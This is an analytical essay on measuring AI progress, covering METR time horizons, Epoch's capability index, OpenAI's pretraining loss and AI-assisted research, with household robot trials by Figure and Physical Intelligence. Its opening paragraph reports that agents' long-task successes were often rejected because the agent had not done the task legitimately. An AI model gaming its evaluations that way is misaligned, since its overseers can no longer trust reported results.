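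Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours in METR's data. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), or grown roughly sevenfold each year. The 80% horizon is much shorter but has grown at about the same rate. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes, because the agent had not done the task legitimately.

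If the trend had continued, the best models would now have a horizon of about 60 hours. METR cannot check this because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It added that warning and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The clearest measure of steady growth became unreliable for the strongest models only months after progress on other measures sped up.

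### A capability index

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, cannot distinguish between two models that both score 0% or both score 100%, and that models improve so quickly that each benchmark is useful for only a short time. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A school could similarly put students who took different exams on one scale, provided that enough of them had taken more than one exam.

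In a mathematics version of the index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known results. On the general index, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. GPT-5 is at about 150 on the same scale.

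Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up since 2023 by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and comparing how well each predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, including ECI and METR's time horizon. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

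The fourth measure, from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. The jump is some evidence against claim 1, but it was spread over several months and several changes of method. It also came in 2024, when AI was contributing little to AI research, so it is poor evidence for the kind of explosion Good described.

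Equal steps on ECI may not represent equal gains in capability, which matters for any statement about speed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model sets the spacing, so a line can bend upward because of how researchers built the scale. Developers also train their models with benchmarks in mind, so the same distortion may account for part of the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and time horizons.

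### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. During the second stage, which is largely reinforcement learning, it practices tasks. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines it as the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in text it had not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

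On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In a METR analysis published two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later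 rate.

This is the sharpest break in any of the measures, but the slow period before it is as odd as the fast period after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. Models became much more useful in those years, mostly through the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

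Loss therefore did not show the acceleration of 2024, and ECI has stayed on its trend despite the acceleration in loss in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If so, the steep line is mostly a backlog clearing. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year, and under this reading that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's lines. There are also worries about the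 measurement itself. The set of held-out code is small, and OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens partway through the record.

If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the explanation will look much weaker. Data from other companies could also help test it, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve.

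None of these measures shows a single release going from ordinary to superhuman ability. Even the fall in loss during 2026 was spread over several models. Claim 1 is right about that, but progress has not kept the steady pace that people often read into the claim.

### How smooth progress produces sudden change

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the AI's error rate on each step halves every six months.

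| Time | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 2% |
| 6 months | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months | 1% | 37% |
| 18 months | 0.5% | 61% |
| 24 months | 0.25% | 78% |
| 30 months | 0.125% | 88% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion each time. But a firm that needs the AI to succeed at three jobs in four before it stops doing them by hand has no use for it at 18 months, and can hand over the whole job at 24. If many firms have a similar threshold, they will all switch within a short period. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so they reach the threshold sooner, but the threshold still exists.

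A price can cross a threshold in the same way, when AI becomes cheaper than the person who does the work now.

Measurement is weakest at the reliability levels that many employers care about. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to its other time horizons, but that trend is not enough to predict when a particular job can safely be handed to AI.

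OpenAI's record shows how hard it is to predict when new abilities will appear. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would give the right token a probability of about 50%, but the loss alone doesn't show what those abilities will be.

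### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although their available computing power had also grown.

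These figures measure research activity, which can increase much more than progress does. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. OpenAI expects progress to increase less than activity, because the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had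 probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

Different ways of analyzing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from every developer included, the figure was 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Some of the evidence also comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

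*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which discusses METR's findings, raises an objection that relies only on public data. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reasoning models had caused the first doubling and AI assistance the second, one might expect the frontier to be advancing four times as fast as before. Instead, each company sped up once. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

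This fits the public data well, and METR's own doubts about late 2025 partly support it. It would not explain why progress should keep accelerating during 2026, so the redacted evidence would matter for that question. AI is very probably speeding up research at the leading companies, since agents now do so much of their coding, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the effect on overall progress is closer to 10% or 100%. Even a confirmed doubling would not settle the argument about the feedback model, although *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the findings as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

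### Test scores and real work

Epoch has tested models on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its graders marked the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, in which none of six models met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

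The models failed mostly because of poor judgment. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A benchmark whose questions each have one right answer would miss most of these failures. Epoch's result still suggests some progress, since two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, while an earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho to automate his own job had failed on every task.

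A similar gap appears in programming. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. METR's time-horizon tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the people who set the task lengths knew no more about the background than a new hire would. An AI with an eight-hour horizon is therefore still far from being able to do an experienced employee's day of work.

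Nearly all of these measurements also use tasks done on a computer. None tests whether a machine can lift a patient or repair a boiler, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude even across economically valuable tasks. These curves don't support claim 3 either, because test scores don't measure social effects. A model can gain ten points overnight while schools, courts and employers carry on as before. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact appears to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

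### Scoring Brooks's four tests

Brooks's requirements seem modest compared with a 12-hour programming task. Most children can do what they require, and developers had little commercial reason to test for it.

Current models partly meet Brooks's standard for object recognition, but only because they can name far more kinds of object than any two-year-old. He was asking for recognition that still works when a chair has an unusual number of legs, and neither time horizons nor pretraining loss measures that. A toddler also recognizes objects while walking among them, which is harder than answering questions about pictures.

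In writing, models have passed the language test by a wide margin. A system that can follow written instructions through hours of programming understands far more than a four-year-old does and can follow a conversation for much longer. Brooks also asked for turn-taking in speech and comprehension despite strong accents and background noise. Text-based measures don't cover those abilities, so this part of the test remains open.

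Social understanding is the most disputed of the four, even though models have already passed the false-belief task that Brooks described. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski used 40 false-belief tasks to test 11 models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each task included control stories in which the person's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

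Ullman had already shown how such results can mislead, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a bag's label says chocolate but the bag contains popcorn, and someone who has not opened it believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because they suggest the model has learned the pattern of the story.

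Strachan and colleagues, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at recognizing a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker knew but gave overly cautious answers.

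All of these models are now old, and their successors are much stronger. But published versions of the tests have been available for years, and the newer models could have learned from them, so a perfect score today would be weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023. Brooks wanted judges who had spent a long time with both the machine and eight-year-olds, and no study has used such judges. The models pass the specific task he chose, but it is still unclear whether they understand the people around them as well as an eight-year-old does.

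Robots fail the dexterity test, because none can yet match a six-year-old across the ordinary tasks that Brooks listed.

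## Trials of household robots and robot hands

A six-year-old who can pick up toys at home can also pick them up at a friend's house, but robots have much more trouble in unfamiliar homes. Since 2025, two American companies, Physical Intelligence and Figure, have published trials in homes their robots had never entered. The results show how far robots lag behind software and where their skills come from. Both findings matter equally for Brooks's claim that general AI will come in a body.

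### From camera images to joint movements

Most robot foundation models for household work are vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a network that has learned from internet data to connect pictures with text, then train it on recordings of robots at work, often operated remotely by a person. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the camera images, the positions of the joints and an instruction such as "pick up the pillow". Training adjusts the network until its output is close to what the operator did next.

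A network large enough to recognize a pillow and work out where it goes is too slow to control a hand as it closes around a glass. *Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes how the company split the work between two networks. The slow one has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and condenses the images and the instruction into a list of numbers representing the goal 7 to 9 times a second. The fast one has 80 million parameters and uses that list and newer images to send commands to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. The robot therefore gets 22 to 29 commands for every update of the goal, and can correct a slipping grasp without waiting for the next update.

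Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) uses a single model for both jobs. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow". A part of the model with 300 million parameters then turns those words into 50 successive joint commands, which cover one second of movement. Because the model writes the step down, developers can teach it the order of steps without recording any new movements. They only need examples such as a photograph of an unmade bed labelled with the right next step.

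The company's later model, π0.7, takes longer prompts. Besides the task, these can include detailed instructions, information about the recording, and a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look at the next stage. The additions specify how to do the task, so the developers can combine recordings from many robots and from sources without robots.

### Why a new home is the hard test

Physical Intelligence says that even impressive demonstrations of dexterity usually take place where the robot trained, or somewhere very similar. Such a robot can still be useful in a factory, which can keep its boxes and shelves the same. But another house might have a lower bed, thicker towels and a wardrobe where the robot needs to stand. There, the robot has to work out how to hold a spoon it has never seen, perhaps in a pile of dirty dishes, and know that shoes don't belong on the bed.

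In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) call this ability transfer and identify it as the main bottleneck. They rated six household chores in February 2026.

| Chore | Rating | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Reliable success at the first attempt |
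| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | A robot that could do the whole job |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Tests on new plants, and less spilled water |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Complete recipes, and learning new ones |

Only the laundry and tidying robots had been shown to work in unfamiliar homes. By contrast, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, because the warehouse can be designed around the robot. Moving around is also easier for robots than handling objects, because a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

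Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but this matters less at home than it sounds. At a fifth of human speed, two hours of chores take ten hours, and the owner can be out for most of that time. Cooking is an exception, because food can burn if the robot works too slowly.

### What π0.5 and π0.7 could do

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on robots with arms and a mobile base, in homes that were not in the model's training data. The robots were asked to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors. The model succeeded at 83% of the individual steps in familiar kinds of task, and at 94% of the steps when the robot had to move unfamiliar kinds of object into a drawer.

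These are averages over steps, so they make a whole chore look easier than it is. If a bedroom has ten things on the floor and a robot has an independent 83% chance of putting each one in the right place, it will get all ten right only 16% of the time.

The company also retrained the model with different kinds of data left out, to measure what each contributed. Without pictures and text from the web, success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74%, although success on familiar tasks barely changed. Success with unfamiliar objects fell to 49% without recordings from other types of robot, and to 31% without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. Web data helped the robot with unfamiliar objects, but recordings of other robots helped more, which gives Brooks some support, at least on physical skills.

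The number of homes in the training data also affected performance. With about 100 training environments, π0.5 performed nearly as well as a version also trained in the test homes. This was probably the study's most encouraging result, because a company can afford to collect data in 100 homes.

π0.7 went further in two directions. It followed instructions in unfamiliar places for jobs with several stages, including ones that used kitchen appliances. It also transferred skills between robots, so that a robot could fold laundry although the developers had no recordings of that robot folding anything. If a skill can move from one body to another as data, then a machine doesn't need a lifetime in its own body to acquire it. That counts against the strong reading of claim 2.

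### Figure's trials in 30 rented homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work in them without any new training. He posted four hours of video. The robot, running the Helix 2.5 model, did three chores. The Chinese technology site 极客公园 gives the counts in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

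| Chore | What counted as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Pillows and duvet in the right position, bed covered | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| Total | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure gave no partial credit and failed any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for those chores. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the graders did not know which model they were scoring, and no tested chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data.

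Figure calls the result "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new to the robot. Developers had trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using recordings from other places. So the trials tested whether a robot can do a chore it knows in an unfamiliar home, not whether it could learn a new chore there.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and trained on the same chore recordings but had not pretrained on Index, the company's collection of human behavior. The model without that pretraining succeeded about 9% of the time. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app with 264,000 downloads, whose users in more than 100 countries have uploaded over 16 million videos.

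The jump from 9% to 56% is strong evidence that recordings of people can teach robots, because everything else stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about how Index compares with the usual method, because the weaker model started from random numbers. Most developers start from a network already trained on web data, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02. A comparison with that kind of model, using the same chore data in the same 30 homes, would be more informative. Figure does say that Helix 2.5, with half as much chore data, matched the success rate Helix 02 had achieved at a single familiar site.

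Other studies also found that recordings of people can help train robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video recorded by people. The model's prediction error fell steadily as video was added, and lower error correlated with better performance on real robots. In *EgoHumanoid* (2026), adding human recordings to robot data improved performance by 51%, most clearly in unfamiliar places. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that human video helped only after the model had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. It then nearly doubled performance in some tests.

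Figure also reports that Helix 2.5's error in predicting the robot's next movement fell each time the company doubled the amount of Index data. The company forecast the error for the largest dataset almost exactly from the results for the three smaller ones. But prediction error doesn't measure how often the robot finishes a chore, so these four results don't show how much data it would take to raise that rate from 56% to 99%.

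The Index data comes from people with bodies, as does the text that language models learn from. Helix 2.5 learned mostly from what those people did in front of a phone, whereas Brooks wanted robots to learn about the world by acting in it.

### Reliability over a day of chores

If a household gives a robot ten chores a day and each has an independent 56% chance of success, the robot finishes an average of 5.6 chores a day. It finishes at least eight on about one day in nine, and all ten on about one day in 330.

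| Success rate per chore | Failed chores per week | Chance of finishing all ten in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 31 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 7 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.07 | 99% |

Rivière and Denain think a robot that does laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. At 90% reliability, a robot that does ten chores a day would still fail at about one of them.

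If the robot noticed every failure and had the same chance of success each time, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 56% to 81%, and a third would raise it to 91%. But trying again won't help if a duvet is too heavy for the robot's grip. And if the robot doesn't notice its failures, the owner must check all ten chores to find the four or five that went wrong. Some failures are also more serious than others, but Figure scores a toy left on the carpet the same as a moment when someone had to stop the robot.

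The scores for whole chores also understate performance on single objects, which is fairly good. If all the toys were equally difficult, a 40% chance of clearing about 14 of them would mean a success rate of roughly 94% per toy. The equivalent for towels is 89%. Sunday Robotics, a rival company, reports that its model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold a garment, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four garments in a row 96% of the time. This suggests that folding itself can become reliable, but it doesn't prove that Sunday's robot is better, because the tests were different.

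Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, responded to Figure's results by saying that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who runs another robotics company, took the 44% failure rate as proof that robots trained by imitation don't generalize at all. His standard, that a robot must work in a new place every time, confuses generalization with reliability. A model whose success rate rises from 9% to 56% in houses it has never entered has clearly generalized to some degree, though it is still too unreliable to work unsupervised.

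### Adding a general language model

极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect from generalization, because it can attempt an unfamiliar task and adjust when something goes wrong. If such a model could run a robot directly, household robots might improve as fast as software does.

Anthropic found that general models handled objects far better when they worked through a network trained in robot movement than when they controlled the robot directly. Newer models have become good at recognizing when that network is about to make a mistake, but the two together still do somewhat worse overall than the network alone. The strongest general models do now help with tasks that the network cannot do by itself.

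That is roughly what Moravec's paradox predicts. Software can reason through hours of programming and still need a separate source of motor skill. This also counts against the weak reading of claim 2, in which general AI simply happens to appear in robots, because the reasoning has appeared first outside robots.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Brooks set out his doubts about robots learning dexterity from video, which come mainly from how much the human hand feels. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense how hard the hand is pulling.

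Brooks points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most learn a rule that maps current sensor readings to what the robot should do at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. π0.5 does some planning, since it writes out its next step before it moves, but it bases that plan on camera images.

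The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and had lost feeling in them only a few minutes earlier. A robot that never had a sense of touch might learn to do the same job another way. One reader of the essay cited Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she could not pick the right object out of a bag by feel alone. Factory workers and nurses do such things all day, and the companies say their robots will replace factory workers without any change to the job.

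### How the predictions about hands have fared

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, proposed a set of "Olympic" events for humanoids, with tasks any eight-year-old could manage, such as cleaning peanut butter off a hand. He expected them to be out of reach for robots that had only cameras and simple grippers, but Physical Intelligence's robots did several within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. He had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but more demonstrations were enough for the company's robots, which, to his surprise, had no such sense.

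This is evidence against Brooks's claim to a reader that current approaches would not learn such tasks at all. But Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across the events and, with the key, were about five times slower than a person. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that lock, and nobody showed it opening a different one.

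Figure has been adding touch to its robots. The company's *Scaling Helix* describes feeding force measurements into the model, and *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors in its hands and a camera in each palm. Figure says these let the robot pick out individual pills. A palm camera, which people lack, can see an object that the robot's fingers hide from its head cameras.

Brooks deserves some credit for saying that ordinary cameras alone would fail and that other sensors might work. But putting touch sensors on the robot solves only part of the problem he raised. The 16 million videos in Index don't record how hard anyone squeezed, so the model has to learn to interpret its touch sensors from the much smaller supply of robot recordings. Brooks prefers a device from MIT that fixes a robot hand alongside a person's hand. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements,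 and its sensors record what it touches. This produces the right kind of data, but slowly, and it can't be collected with a phone.

The September trials don't settle the argument, because Figure's three chores depend little on touch. Holson had already explained why towels are easy for robots with poor hands. A robot can pinch and pull them, see whether the grip is good, and be off by a centimeter or more without spoiling the result. Toys and duvets don't need precise handling either. Success at finding a key at the bottom of an unfamiliar bag or fastening a child's coat would be far better evidence.

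### Why a falling robot is dangerous

Brooks's other objection is that walking humanoids can injure people when they fall. A humanoid that starts to tip puts energy into its motors to stay upright. If it falls anyway, its legs are already moving fast and may hit someone nearby. A larger humanoid needs much more energy to keep its balance, so people who feel safe around small ones are wrong to assume that larger ones are about as safe.

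If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its volume and mass grow eightfold (2³), and moving its limbs at the same speed takes eight times as much energy. For a robot 50% taller, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. Brooks adds that the true figure could be higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold when the height doubles. The bigger robot may therefore need thicker, heavier legs.

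The energy released in a fall grows even more steeply with a robot's height. It equals mass × gravity × the distance the center of mass drops, which also doubles when the robot's height doubles. A 10-kilogram robot that is 90 centimeters tall, with its center of mass halfway up, releases about 10 × 9.8 × 0.45 = 44 joules if it falls flat. A robot of the same shape that is 1.8 meters tall weighs 80 kilograms and releases 80 × 9.8 × 0.9 = 706 joules, or 16 times as much. That is about the energy of a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped ten meters.

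Making the tall robot lighter reduces the energy of a fall only in proportion to the weight saved. At 40 kilograms it still releases eight times as much energy as the small one, and it would have to weigh 5 kilograms to match it. Soft padding reduces the peak force by spreading the impact over a longer time, but the energy stays the same. A wheeled robot with a low center of mass avoids most of the problem because it stays upright when the power fails. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels.

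Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot. Industrial sites usually keep such robots in areas that people don't enter. A reader who evidently works at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told Brooks that the company expected to have a robot safe enough to work outside those areas within 24 months, and called this a conservative estimate. Brooks advised against expecting it that soon. Even if the company is right, its estimate was for factories, where the workers are adults with safety training.

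A home robot can't keep its distance from people. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a person handing the robot a basket in Figure's videos, so at least one person was well within the 3 meters. Hundreds of trials without a serious fall would be encouraging, but a test of this size would rarely reveal injuries that occur once in 10,000 hours.

### Home navigation, and who ran the tests

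Brooks said in July 2026 that no demonstration of home navigation existed, but Figure had reported in *Project Go-Big* (2025) that Helix could follow commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table" in cluttered homes after learning to navigate from human video alone. Brooks had looked at the videos and found the homes in them "distinctly unmessy", unlike any that ordinary people live in.

The September trials are a better answer. The robot had to find scattered toys, walk around furniture and get to the far side of a bed in houses it had never entered, and Figure counted its failures. If the missing demonstration was of a robot moving around an unfamiliar room well enough to do a job there, these trials largely provide it. But each chore could be finished within one room, and none required the robot to search the house for laundry, climb stairs, or cope with a dog or a closed door. The trials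 therefore don't demonstrate home navigation in that broader sense. 极客公园's reporter thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show apartments, so they may also have been tidier than most.

Company trials are good at showing that something is possible, and Figure's were better than most. At the launch of Helix 02, Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the film had taken. This time Figure published 183 failures, which a company interested only in publicity would have left out.

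Figure chose the chores, the houses and the time limits, and those choices can change the result greatly. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. This doesn't contradict Figure's 44%, because the tasks were different, but neither number is the failure rate of household robots in general.

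Independent testing is difficult because every trial needs a robot and a person to reset the room. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes one solution, RoboArena, in which developers submit their models and volunteers compare them in pairs on real robots. The models earn ratings from these comparisons, much as chess players do from individual games. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams have already abused the system by volunteering to judge other models and then often leaving their assigned comparisons unfinished.

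Neither kind of test measures how a robot performs over a month. Figure's staff reset the room before every trial, so the toys always started within the robot's reach. In an ordinary home, if the robot kicked a toy under the sofa, the toy would still be there the next day.

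## Counts of robots in use at home, at work and on the road

Robot vacuum cleaners have been used in ordinary, untidy homes for longer than any other robots. Brooks and two other engineers from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab founded iRobot in 1990, and the company introduced its first Roomba in 2002. It has sold more than 50 million devices since then, according to The Robot Report, about 20 times the total Brooks gave in his 2007 keynote. If general AI were going to develop inside household robots, the Roomba would be the obvious place to look for its early stages.

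### Two decades of the Roomba

The first Roombas crossed a room more or less at random. Later ones map the house and steer by the map, and *China’s robots—from ‘factory brains’ to vacuums* (Gordon, 2025) mentions Chinese models that can pick up socks. Robot vacuums improved with each generation, as Brooks expected, but almost entirely at cleaning floors. A Roomba still can't clear a table, and nothing in its history so far looks like a step towards general intelligence.

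Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion. According to Summerfield's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy*, the deal collapsed under regulatory scrutiny, and Amazon owed iRobot $94 million for ending it. Fortune (2025) reports that iRobot's value fell from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million in December 2025, when it filed for bankruptcy, though it still had 42% of the American market for robot vacuums. iRobot (2026) announced in January that the sale to its main manufacturer and lender, the Chinese company Picea, was complete.

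Picea alone has made and sold more than 20 million robot vacuums, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that people don't want household robots. Brooks expected ordinary commercial pressure to take robots from mild to general intelligence, but a company losing ground in vacuum cleaners has little money for the much harder research that a general household robot would need.

In his 2004 column, Brooks compared the robots of that year with the computers of 1978. On that schedule, 2026 corresponds to 2000, when the US Census Bureau found a computer in 51% of American homes. Robot vacuums have become more common in homes, though more slowly than computers did. iRobot's running total grew from 2.5 million to 50 million in a little over 18 years, or about 18% a year. Robots that do several kinds of housework have barely begun to reach homes.

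Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, wrote that he didn't own a robot and suspected his readers didn't either. Some of them surely own a Roomba, but perhaps people stop calling a machine a robot once it does one dull job reliably.

### Factory robots and humanoids

Industry has long used robots successfully. Mulgan puts the number of industrial robots worldwide at more than four million, with China accounting for over half of new installations. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that most robots in Chinese factories stand in one place and do a single job, such as assembly or sorting. Such machines need very little intelligence, so their number is almost no evidence for claim 2.

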